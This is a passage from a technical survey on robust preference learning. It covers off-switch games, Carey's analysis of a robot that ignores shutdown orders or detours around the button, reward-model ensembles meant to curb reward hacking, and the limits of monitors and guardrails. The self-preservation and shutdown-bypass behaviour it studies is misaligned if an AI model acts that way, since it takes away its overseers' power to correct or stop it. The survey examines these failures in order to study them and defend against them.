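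Xu and Kankanhalli recommend asking raters to rank three or more answers at a time, which makes the predictions less sensitive but costs more to collect. They also suggest weakening very strong preferences in the training data for general-purpose systems. If the designer knows which comparison matters, showing raters A and B side by side is simpler. If they choose A 70% of the time, allowing for the same random clicks changes the estimate only from 70% to 70.4%.

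## The off-switch game when the robot's prior is wrong

In the cases so far, a designer or overseer decides what to do with the inferred preferences, but a robot can also use them to decide whether to consult a person. If a bad prior makes the robot too sure of what the person wants, it has no reason to ask, and the person may never get the chance to correct the robot.

### Why an uncertain robot defers

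*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to one robot, one human and one proposed action. The human knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and tries to get the human as much value as possible. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

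A human who never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which can't be lower than the value of acting or of switching off. Deferring is strictly best whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice, and Rob's belief about its value to her is uniform between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees with probability 60% and gains 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident that Alice would want the hotel, with a belief uniform between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.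 Rob should still ask, but the advantage of asking shrinks from 8 to 0.5.

Small mistakes can erase the 0.5 advantage of asking. Neth points out that Rob might hear Alice over a noisy line and mistake a yes for a no. If Rob mishears a share δ of Alice's answers, asking is worth 40.5 − 41δ, and booking outright is better once δ exceeds 1.2%. The less confident Rob should keep asking until δ reaches 31%.

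Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a case in which the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow U. As σ shrinks to zero, only the loss from corrections remains, so a robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. This is sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution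 to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the value of a robot that a designer programs for a population of customers, and find that it is highest when the variance of the robot's belief equals that of the correct posterior. If the variance is higher, the robot is more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The designer therefore has to give the robot the right amount of uncertainty, which requires a good prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

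### A shutdown order that changes nothing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines those effects. A corrigible system accepts correction, and CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the family of games in which a robot tries to maximize a reward function that only the human fully knows. Carey's robot has to infer one number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its prior over θ is correct, but the formula it uses to turn θ into a reward may not be. A safe route is worth 1, and a risky route is really worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ for the risky route instead.

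The faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky route for any θ, so it takes that route whatever the human recommends. With 5% probability, the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the risky route loses 50. This case lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, while the other cases raise it by at most 1.9, since none yields more than 2. The expected value is therefore negative however well the human plays.

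Carey then adds a shutdown button on the risky route and tries several ways of making it work.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Can the human expect a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
| Hard-coded obedience | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Hard-coded obedience, with a detour around the button | Takes the detour | No |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | No |
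| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and the detour costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and the detour pays a little | Takes the detour | No |

Hard-coding works until the robot finds a way to bypass the button. The faulty robot expects to lose a large reward if the human shuts it down, and bypassing the button removes that risk. Compensating the robot so that it is indifferent to shutdown works only if bypassing the button is slightly worse for the robot than leaving it in place. Carey sees no reason to expect this, since the robot might find another use for the button's parts.

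The errors in these games are in the reward formula, but Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failures. Suppose the formula is correct but the prior gives θ = 1 too little probability. The human orders a robot on the risky route to shut down, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot assumes that humans give the wrong order 1% of the time, the order multiplies the odds on θ = 1 by 99. Shutting down is the better choice once the probability of θ = 1 exceeds 1/26, so the robot obeys if its prior on θ = 1 was above about 0.04%. Below that, it treats the order as a mistake and continues. If it assumes that humans err 10% of the time, it obeys only if its prior was above 0.44%. A prior has to be very wrong to cause trouble here, but people seldom check whether a possibility they consider remote has a probability of 1 in 200 or 1 in 5,000.

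Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for cases in which other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward formula and the list of actions all being free of critical errors. This is Carey's response to a possible defense of the original game, that every method fails when someone implements it badly. Carey asks for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a robot with no incentive to remove it, and thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the same framework.

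Later work has mostly confirmed that the result is fragile. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference weakens if the robot is overconfident or if human interventions are a poor guide to what people want. Citing Carey, it adds that a wrong prior over human values or rationality can leave a robot incorrigible. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot shuts down when it should if four conditions hold: the robot can tell what the human values, it controls its own shutdown, the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily, and the robot knows what the human has observed. A robot with a wrong prior may not meet the first condition.

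A robot with a correct prior may also have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of the operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the human knows which version is running. Old code earns 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one, while new code earns 5 on the new system and loses 5 on the old one. If all four combinations are equally likely, always asking yields 1 on average. Running old code without asking, and asking only about new code, yields 1.75. If the assistant could tell the human everything it had observed, it could always defer without losing value.

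### Three rules for choosing with many priors

A class of priors gives each act a range of expected values, so the robot needs a rule for choosing among acts. The maximin rule, under which the chatbot asked the rater first, picks the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Two other rules discard some acts but may leave several. Maximality discards an act if some other act has a higher expected value under every prior in the class. E-admissibility keeps an act only if it has the highest expected value under at least one prior.

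The three rules treat asking differently if the chatbot example is changed so that asking is worth 0.45 instead of 0.6. The probability that the rater wants accuracy still ranges from 17% to 95%. Under any single prior, either the accurate answer or the long one is worth at least 0.5, so asking is never the best act and E-admissibility discards it. Maximality keeps asking because each answer is worth less than 0.45 under some prior. The maximin rule still chooses asking because 0.45 is well above the lowest value of either answer.

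The maximin rule can therefore choose an act that is not optimal under any single belief in the class, which some people would count against it. But the other two rules often leave several acts, and the designer then has to specify how the robot should choose among them.

### The game with a contaminated prior

The rules matter in the off-switch game when a robot is confident and the human is a little unreliable. Suppose an action is worth +1 if it is harmless and −10 if it is harmful. The robot's reference prior gives a 99% probability that it is harmless, and the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time in either case. Under this prior the expected values are

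acting: 0.99×1 − 0.01×10 = 0.89

deferring: 0.99×0.9×1 − 0.01×0.1×10 = 0.881

doing nothing: 0

The robot acts without asking because it expects that giving the human a veto would lose a little value. Humans refuse 10.8% of the time in this model, and under this prior almost 92% of the refusals are mistakes. Even a refused action has an expected value of about +0.08.

Now replace the prior with Berger and Berliner's contamination class at ε = 0.1. The adversary puts the free tenth of the probability on the harmful reward function, and the lowest expected values become

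acting: 0.9×0.89 + 0.1×(−10) ≈ −0.20

deferring: 0.9×0.881 + 0.1×(−1) ≈ 0.69

The −1 appears because the human lets one harmful action in ten through. A maximin robot prefers deferring by a wide margin. It would defer at any ε above about 0.001, because a robot with a single prior starts to defer once the probability of harm passes 1.1%, and that probability is already 1% under the reference prior. Deferring lowers the expected payoff by only 0.009 per decision if the reference prior is right, whereas acting without asking lowers it by 0.89 if the true probability of harm is 10.9%, the highest the class allows.

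Maximality and E-admissibility both rule out doing nothing but don't choose between acting and deferring, since acting is best at the lowest probabilities of harm in the class and deferring is best at the rest. A designer could add an instruction to defer whenever the rule permits it, which gives the same result as the maximin rule at ε = 0.1. But above an ε of about 0.47, the lowest value of deferring falls below zero, because a human who is wrong one time in ten might let too much harm through. The maximin robot then does nothing, while a robot with the added instruction still defers to the human.

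The contaminated prior also makes the robot defer to much less reliable people. Under the reference prior alone, it defers only if the human errs less than 9.2% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the maximin robot defers to a human who errs up to 45% of the time. A self-driving car with this rule might well let a toddler switch it off. If the human errs 40% of the time and the reference prior is right, deferring reduces the expected value from 0.89 to about 0.55.

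Doubt about the human has the opposite effect. If the human's error rate could be anything from 10% to 60%, like that of the rater who might be worse than chance, the lowest value of deferring is about −0.30, and the maximin robot does nothing. Neth makes a more general objection. A robot with imprecise probabilities or an aversion to ambiguity doesn't always value information, partly because of dilation, so it may have no reason to consult the human. Designers who give a robot a class of priors therefore lose the general guarantee that it will defer, even though the class produces deference in this example.

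Neth adds that an ordinary expected-value maximiser can also have reason to refuse free information if it gives any probability to updating its beliefs incorrectly. Since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, a realistic robot probably should. (It is also unclear how far any of this applies to chatbots. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such decision rules.)

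### When the harmful reward function is missing

Contamination can help even if the reference prior gives the harmful reward function zero probability. The robot then expects 1 from acting and 0.9 from deferring, but under the maximin rule it switches to deferring once ε exceeds about 1.1%. But if the harmful function isn't on the list of candidates, the robot acts at every ε, even 100%.

Carey's sign error causes the same problem with two candidates on the list. Under the faulty formula, the risky route is worth 2 if θ = 0 and 54 if θ = 1. An adversary who controls the entire prior can lower the risky route's expected value only to 2, which still beats the safe route's 1. The maximin robot therefore takes the risky route, as the robot with a single prior did.

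A designer could add a catch-all candidate for harms that nobody has thought of, but the assumed size of the harm would then determine the robot's behaviour. In the version with a prior of zero on harm and ε = 0.1, the maximin robot acts if the unnamed harm is smaller than 1, defers if it is between 1 and 81, and does nothing if it is larger. Feedback can't supply this number, because it is how bad a harm the designer failed to imagine could be. A limit on the loss would have to come from outside the reward model, for example from a cap on how much money the robot can spend without approval.

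### People who cannot rank the options

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U, but the game doesn't model how the robot formed it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Here the human sends a set of comparisons, and the robot uses them to update a prior over the human's utility function, which scores the options much as a reward function does. The robot then recommends a new option and can carry it out, keep the status quo or defer to the human.

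Deferring to the human is provably always optimal if the robot is uncertain about the human's utility function and the human makes no mistakes. If the human does make mistakes, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deferring to be optimal. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots using three methods that approximated the full posterior did defer, and their decisions were similar. The usual reward model is also a single best estimate, so a robot that relies on one may fail to defer too.

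The robots in these simulations had a well-chosen prior, because the experimenters drew the human's utility function from the same family that the robots assumed. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a real human and robot are unlikely to share knowledge of a prior. They suggest studying priors that favour deferring, particularly when the stakes are high. A contaminated prior, used with the maximin rule, is one candidate, at least for harms that the designer has listed.

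People may also lack a single ranking for the robot to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers a person with two conflicting utility functions. For example, an online shop employee might have to choose between refunding a customer at once and asking for the product back. Suppose the immediate refund is 5 points better for goodwill and 4 points worse for cost. If the employee has no settled exchange rate between the two, the options are incomparable.

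If the employee has to choose anyway, they might weigh goodwill against cost a little differently each time. They choose the immediate refund whenever the weight on goodwill exceeds 0.44. If that weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they choose the refund about 71% of the time and otherwise ask for the product back. But when one option is better for both goodwill and cost, they choose it every time.

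A robot that assumes a single utility function interprets these reversals as errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if the weights don't vary much, a rational person who chooses this way appears boundedly rational to the robot, meaning rational but prone to mistakes. The apparent mistakes are most frequent when the trade-off is close. A robot that is certain of the person's utility function then has no reason to defer. If the robot in the contaminated example treated 29% of the employee's choices as errors, that rate would be far above the 9.2% at which it stops deferring under its reference prior.

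They conclude that the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences is flawed from the start, because it makes raters pick a winner. This goes further than their proof, which applies only to a robot with no uncertainty. An uncertain robot might still defer to someone who appears inconsistent. But they sensibly advise letting raters say that they can't compare two answers, since a forced choice hides whether a rater was careless or faced a real dilemma.

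The robot can then learn several utility functions instead of one. In a demonstration with a simulated person, Benavoli and colleagues recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices, up to changes that would not affect the choices. They also prove that, with incomplete preferences, no other act dominates deferring to a rational person. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single utility function, where deferring is the best act. Acting may also be undominated, so the designer again needs a rule for choosing between acting and deferring. Benavoli and colleagues expect the robot to defer more often in practice, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one.

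They also respond to the criticism that robots should learn with sets of probabilities. They think this criticism confuses the robot's learning with the person's preferences, because a robot with an ordinary single prior can learn that someone's preferences are incomplete. The distinction is useful, but a class of priors is still needed, because a person may rank every option perfectly and still face a robot whose prior is wrong.

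For shutdown orders, Benavoli and colleagues propose something closer to Carey's hard-coded robot. They rank outcomes first by whether the robot obeyed the shutdown instruction, and compare results on the task only when outcomes are equal in that respect. They do this instead of adding a bonus for obeying, which would have to grow with the number of tasks to outweigh everything the robot could gain by continuing. The designer can build the ranking in, so it doesn't depend on a prior over the person's other preferences. However, their model doesn't cover planning over time, and they note that a robot that plans ahead might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later. Carey's faulty robot did something similar when it took the detour.

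## Planning against the worst of several sampled reward functions

Most developers work with a short list of reward functions rather than a full class of priors. The system samples the list from a single posterior, or the developer trains several reward models. The system then looks for behaviour that does tolerably well under the worst of them. This applies the maximin rule to a list, so the protection depends on which reward functions the list includes.

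### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The engineer writes a reward function that works well on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava. The engineer never chose a value for lava, so the value the function gives it is arbitrary, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

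Their solution treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. They assume that an engineer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces good behaviour in the training environment, meaning the one the engineer had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

Here β represents how good the engineer is at writing reward functions. No training map contains lava, so a reward function that penalises lava would produce the same behaviour on those maps as one that ignores it. The written reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about the value of lava, and its posterior over that value stays as wide as its prior.

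The robot then draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and picks the route whose worst score over the sample is highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the worst score separately at each step of the route. This is more cautious, because each step's worst score can come from a different reward function, giving a combination that no single function contains. It also worked substantially better, which they think is because the sample was small. The step-by-step version works if one sampled function penalises lava and another penalises grass, while the whole-route version needs a single function that captures the worst case for every terrain.

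On simulated test maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot avoided lava that the literal robot drove into. It also did so in a harder version that replaced the terrain labels with 50 raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the readings into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference problem was harder because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using reward functions that were weighted sums of the raw readings.

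The robot avoids lava because the prior made reward functions that penalise lava heavily reasonably probable, so some appeared in the sample. With a prior that favoured mild values for lava, the same robot would have crossed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior covers something close to the true reward function. They also point out that the robot avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as firmly as it avoids lava. They expected follow-up questions to the engineer to help. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) introduced a system that selects the most informative questions, each asking the engineer to choose between reward functions. The system substantially outperformed the original method in test environments.

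### The worst tail of one posterior

Planning for the single worst reward function can paralyse a system. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst tail)

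The averages are over the posterior. The worst tail is the 1 − α share of reward functions under which the policy scores lowest, and its average is known in finance as the conditional value at risk. With α = 0.99 and 2,000 sampled reward functions, the tail contains 20 samples. The objective ignores risk when λ is 1 and counts only the tail when λ is 0.

In one test, a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The factory never replaces parts when λ = 1, but when λ = 0 it always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduce the average return and greatly improve returns in the tail.

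In another test, the most cautious policy depends on which quantity's tail is measured, even though the posterior stays the same. A demonstrator walks over white cells and avoids red ones, but never visits a corner from which the quickest way out crosses red. When the tail is that of the robot's own return, the most cautious policy takes a short cut through one red cell, because a long walk over white cells might also have a low return. The policy avoids red completely if the tail instead measures how much worse the robot does than the demonstrator.

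*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to problems with continuous actions and unknown dynamics. Neither version deals with a bad prior. If readers have no good prior, Brown and colleagues refer them to James Berger's overview of robust Bayesian analysis. They also warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, because the policy is robust only to the uncertainty that the system represents.

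### Reward functions that never get sampled

The action from the off-switch example is worth +1 if it is harmless and −10 if it is harmful. For this action, before any feedback has arrived, the table compares caution within one posterior (the worst-tail average at α = 0.99) with a bound across priors (the lowest expected value under Berger and Berliner's contamination class at ε = 0.1).

| Reference probability of harm | Chance that 2,000 samples include the harmful function | Average of the worst 1% | Lowest expected value, ε = 0.1 |
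|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | −10 | −0.20 |
| 0.1% | 86% | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 0.01% | 18% | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |

When the probability of harm is 1%, the tail average is far more pessimistic than the contamination bound, because the whole tail is harmful and the average ignores the other 99%. When the probability is 0.01%, the tail average is almost as optimistic as an ordinary average. The contamination bound hardly changes from row to row, since the adversary can always put a tenth of the prior on harm.

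The average of the worst 1% is also a worst case over a class of beliefs, because it equals the lowest expected value over all beliefs that make no reward function more than 100 times as probable as the posterior does. Like a density-ratio class, this class only rescales the posterior's probabilities, so a reward function with zero posterior probability stays at zero.

BROIL can come much closer to contamination than this. With λ = 0.9 and α very near 1, its objective becomes 0.9 times the average plus 0.1 times the worst sampled value. This is the contamination formula at ε = 0.1, applied to the posterior, except that the adversary can only use reward functions in the sample. A designer who is worried about a particular harm could therefore add the corresponding reward function by hand. Rob-ReL doesn't depend on which reward functions are sampled, because it searches the whole feasible set,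 but it has no prior to give absurd ones less weight.

### Several reward models in place of one

Sampling from a full posterior is difficult for the large neural networks that score chatbot answers, so developers instead train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in some detail of their training. They do this to prevent overoptimisation, in which a chatbot's score from the reward model keeps rising while people's opinion of its answers starts to fall.

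Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to Rₖ that k reward models give an answer:

mean = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k

minimum = the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ

variance-penalised score = mean − c × variance

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and a fifth gives it −3. The mean is 1, the minimum is −3, and with c = 0.5 the penalised score is −1. Another answer gets 0.8 from all five models, so its mean, minimum and penalised score are all 0.8. The first answer ranks higher by the mean, but the second ranks higher by the minimum and the penalised score.

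In their experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. Each ensemble had five much smaller models, trained from the same pretrained network on the same labels but with different random seeds. Real raters often disagree about a quarter of the time, so in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. The chatbot then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest.

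All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the penalised score did not. When the researchers trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised score reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a design that needs less computing power, one network with three separate output layers, also reduces overoptimisation compared with a single reward model.

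These are good results, but random label flips are the kind of error that ensembles handle best. If raters share a taste for long answers, all five models learn it from the same labels. Another reward model stood in for the raters, so the experiments don't show what people would have thought of the answers.

### Choosing among the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that the three rules are versions of one formula. It imagines an adversary who can shift probability among the possible rewards for an answer but pays a price for doing so, which a constant β sets. The resulting score is

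−β log(average of e^(−r/β))

where the average is over the distribution of the reward r. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move anything and the score is the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the score falls to the minimum. The variance-penalised score, with c = 1/(2β), is exactly right if the reward has a normal distribution and an approximation otherwise.

The approximation can be poor. Suppose eight reward models give an answer 2 points and two give it −1, so the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. With c = 2.5, the penalised score is −2.2, which is lower than any model's score. The exact formula gives −0.68. With only five models, the variance estimate also has a relative error of about 71%, even when the rewards are normally distributed.

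This adversary also works within one distribution. The penalty for giving any probability to an outcome that the distribution rules out is infinite, so a reward that no member of the ensemble assigns can't affect the score.

Taking the minimum also requires the reward functions to share a zero point, which preference comparisons don't supply. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 2. The minimum is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. If we add 5 points to both of the second model's scores, the minimum is 3 for A and 2 for B, so A wins, even though neither model's ranking has changed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Helping or Herding?* by training each model to keep its scores centred near zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem with their robot, and got the best results by measuring every reward function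 against typical behaviour in the training environment.

The same ambiguity complicates claims about how much reward models disagree. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread could come from different zero points, which wouldn't affect any choice between answers. They propose letting a chatbot drift less from its original behaviour where the variance in scores is high. In a toy problem with three possible answers, this cut the risk of doing worse than the original from 39% to 0.15%. But their model assumes that errors average to zero and are independent across answers, so it doesn't account for an error that every reward model makes. The toy calculation also uses the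 true variances rather than estimates.

### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues tested directly for shared errors. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each, for a total of 25. They did this for three model sizes and three tasks. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

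When a reward model chose the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice much lower than models from the same run did. Reward models with a common pretrained base therefore tend to overrate the same answers, and this was still true of the larger models. On two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

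An ensemble whose members share a pretrained base therefore understates the range. Its members agree on some answers where models from separate pretraining runs would disagree, even if those runs differed only in their random seed. Most ensembles share a base because repeating the pretraining is expensive. Coste and colleagues' five-member ensembles also shared one.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models, and that ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did best. Taking the minimum score worked less well than the other ways of combining scores. No ensemble prevented every failure, because sometimes all its members gave high scores to the same bad outputs. Summaries became too short when the training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded quality, and chatbots overused formulaic answers.

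Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on the overlap. Let J models score an answer, with errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ. The error of their mean score then has variance

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging ten models cuts the error variance to a tenth if their errors are independent. If each error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however many models are used. In an audit of real models, four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8.

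The remaining error matters more as the chatbot searches harder for a high score. Afrin and Shihab prove that when an ensemble picks the best of K answers, on average it overrates its choice by at most √(2 log K) standard deviations of its error, excluding any offset that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The proof assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The limit is 2.6 standard deviations for the best of 32 answers and 4.3 for the best of 12,500. Adding models to the ensemble lowers the standard deviation, but not below the level set by the errors that its models share.

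Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a more optimistic theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Under assumptions they call mild, the gap between a chatbot trained on the average of n reward models and the ideal result shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it. This can hold only if the models' errors average out. If every model overrates confident answers, their average will too, however many there are.

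### What the scores cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without outside information or further assumptions, an overseer cannot detect an ensemble's shared errors from its scores. Suppose every model gives an answer 7 points. The answer may deserve 7, or it may deserve 2 and every model may overrate it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, with no disagreement between models. The proof extends this to all answers at once by adding any pattern to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error. The scores don't change, so both explanations remain in the feasible set.

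Checking for shared errors therefore requires an outside measure of quality. The noise in a single imperfect measure can't be distinguished from an error that all the models share. Two measures with independent errors would solve this, and Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee from two such measures. They tested it on school mathematics problems, where exact answers provided one of the measures. With 80 pairs of answers the guarantee held, but its bounds were as wide as the scoring scale allowed. They estimate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.

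The outlook is worse for questions of value. Afrin and Shihab compared two answer-scoring models that could serve as outside measures. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Most of what people want from a chatbot has no answer key that could replace these models.

The mathematics problems were also used to compare six ways of using five models. A small chatbot wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Selecting by the plain mean gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for the minimum and 7.5% for the best single model. No method's picks were reliably better or worse than the mean's. With so few correct answers, the test could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no reason to think that a cleverer formula makes up for shared errors.

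Training the members on different data helps with a different problem, which is scarce data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) divide the comparisons into separate parts and train one copy of the chatbot on each. The final system favours answers to which every copy assigns a high probability. They prove that, with a finite list of prompts and answers, the system can compete with any policy that the data cover well. It also outperformed the standard method on chatbots with up to 34 billion parameters. The copies can disagree because each was trained on different comparisons, so their disagreement reflects how little data there is. It does not reveal a habit that all the raters share, because that habit is present in every part of the data.

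### Committing only when the ranges separate

Credal language models treat an ensemble as a credal set. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) train five small add-ons, called adapters, for one language model on the same questions, varying the adapters' size, learning rate and sample of the data. Each adapter gives every possible answer a probability. The lowest of the five is the answer's lower probability and the highest is its upper probability.

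The model commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other answer, so every distribution in the credal set gives it the highest probability. Otherwise the model returns every answer whose upper probability is at least as high as the highest lower probability. This rule is stricter than a unanimous vote. Suppose one adapter gives A 50% and B 45%, while another gives A 40% and B 30%. Both give A the higher probability, but A's lower probability is 40% and B's upper probability is 45%, so the model returns both answers. Maximality and E-admissibility would leave only A.

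On multiple-choice questions, the models committed 73% to 91% of the time and were right in 89% to 98% of those cases. On questions about a passage, they committed on 31% to 48% of the prompts, and on only 4% to 8% after the researchers swapped in the wrong passage. No one had to set a confidence threshold. The ranges were also reasonably accurate. When Manchingal and colleagues sorted the answers into 30 groups by confidence, the observed accuracy fell inside the range for 24 of them. The misses were mostly in the most confident groups, where the five adapters agreed slightly too closely.

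The threshold for the lower probability can also reflect how bad a wrong answer is. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ and silence 0, the maximin rule is to answer when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). An overseer who requires 90% is thus treating a wrong approval as nine times as bad as a right one is good.

These experiments test agreement about facts, which is easier to check than agreement about what people want. Manchingal and colleagues also compared harmful requests with harmless ones. One model committed on 97% of the harmful requests and 38% of the harmless ones. The committed answers were refusals, because safety training had taught all the adapters to refuse. An overseer who took agreement as a sign that a request was safe would have been misled, because agreement was more common on harmful requests.

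### How far the spread can replace a range over priors

If reward models whose scores share a zero point fit the feedback equally well but disagree about an answer, the feedback hasn't settled how good that answer is, and the overseer has a reason to look more closely. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the feedback has settled it. Manchingal and colleagues prove that adding models to an ensemble can only widen its range of scores. They acknowledge that five adapters cover too few of the plausible ways to train the model, and that all the adapters can agree and still share an error from their common base.

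The spread across an ensemble also has no stated meaning. A contamination class at ε = 0.1 specifies how much of the prior is in doubt and which distributions an adversary may substitute for that part. Ensemble members differ in random seed, data order or training settings, and nobody knows which priors over reward functions these differences correspond to. The members usually share one rater model, so the spread doesn't reflect uncertainty about the raters.

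The chatbot's raters want either candour or an imitation of it, and comparisons between candid and flattering answers fit both hypotheses. What a reward model learns from them therefore depends on which cue is easier to detect. If a blunt tone is easier to detect than honesty, all five members will probably learn tone, agree closely, and give a high score to a blunt answer that is wrong. The contamination class would still give the imitation a probability of up to 12%.

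A designer can narrow this gap by choosing reward models for the assumptions they make. One could assume that raters are hurried and favour length, and another could score only tone. Manchingal and colleagues similarly suggest, as future work, training adapters to disagree along explicit hypotheses about how conditions might change. The designer could then add 0.9 times the reference model's score to 0.1 times the lowest score, which gives a lower bound with a stated ε of 0.1. An overseer could also see which assumption produced the lowest score. The bound would cover only the hypotheses that the designer had thought to include.

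## Probability bounds used to block harmful actions

A separate program, called a guardrail, can do the job of an overseer who sees only the worst case. When an AI system proposes an action, the guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that bound is too high.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that uses an upper bound on the probability of harm. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' harm estimates could underestimate the risk if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be too low, but using it would give the most eccentric member a veto. Their bounds therefore also account for how plausible each theory is given the data.

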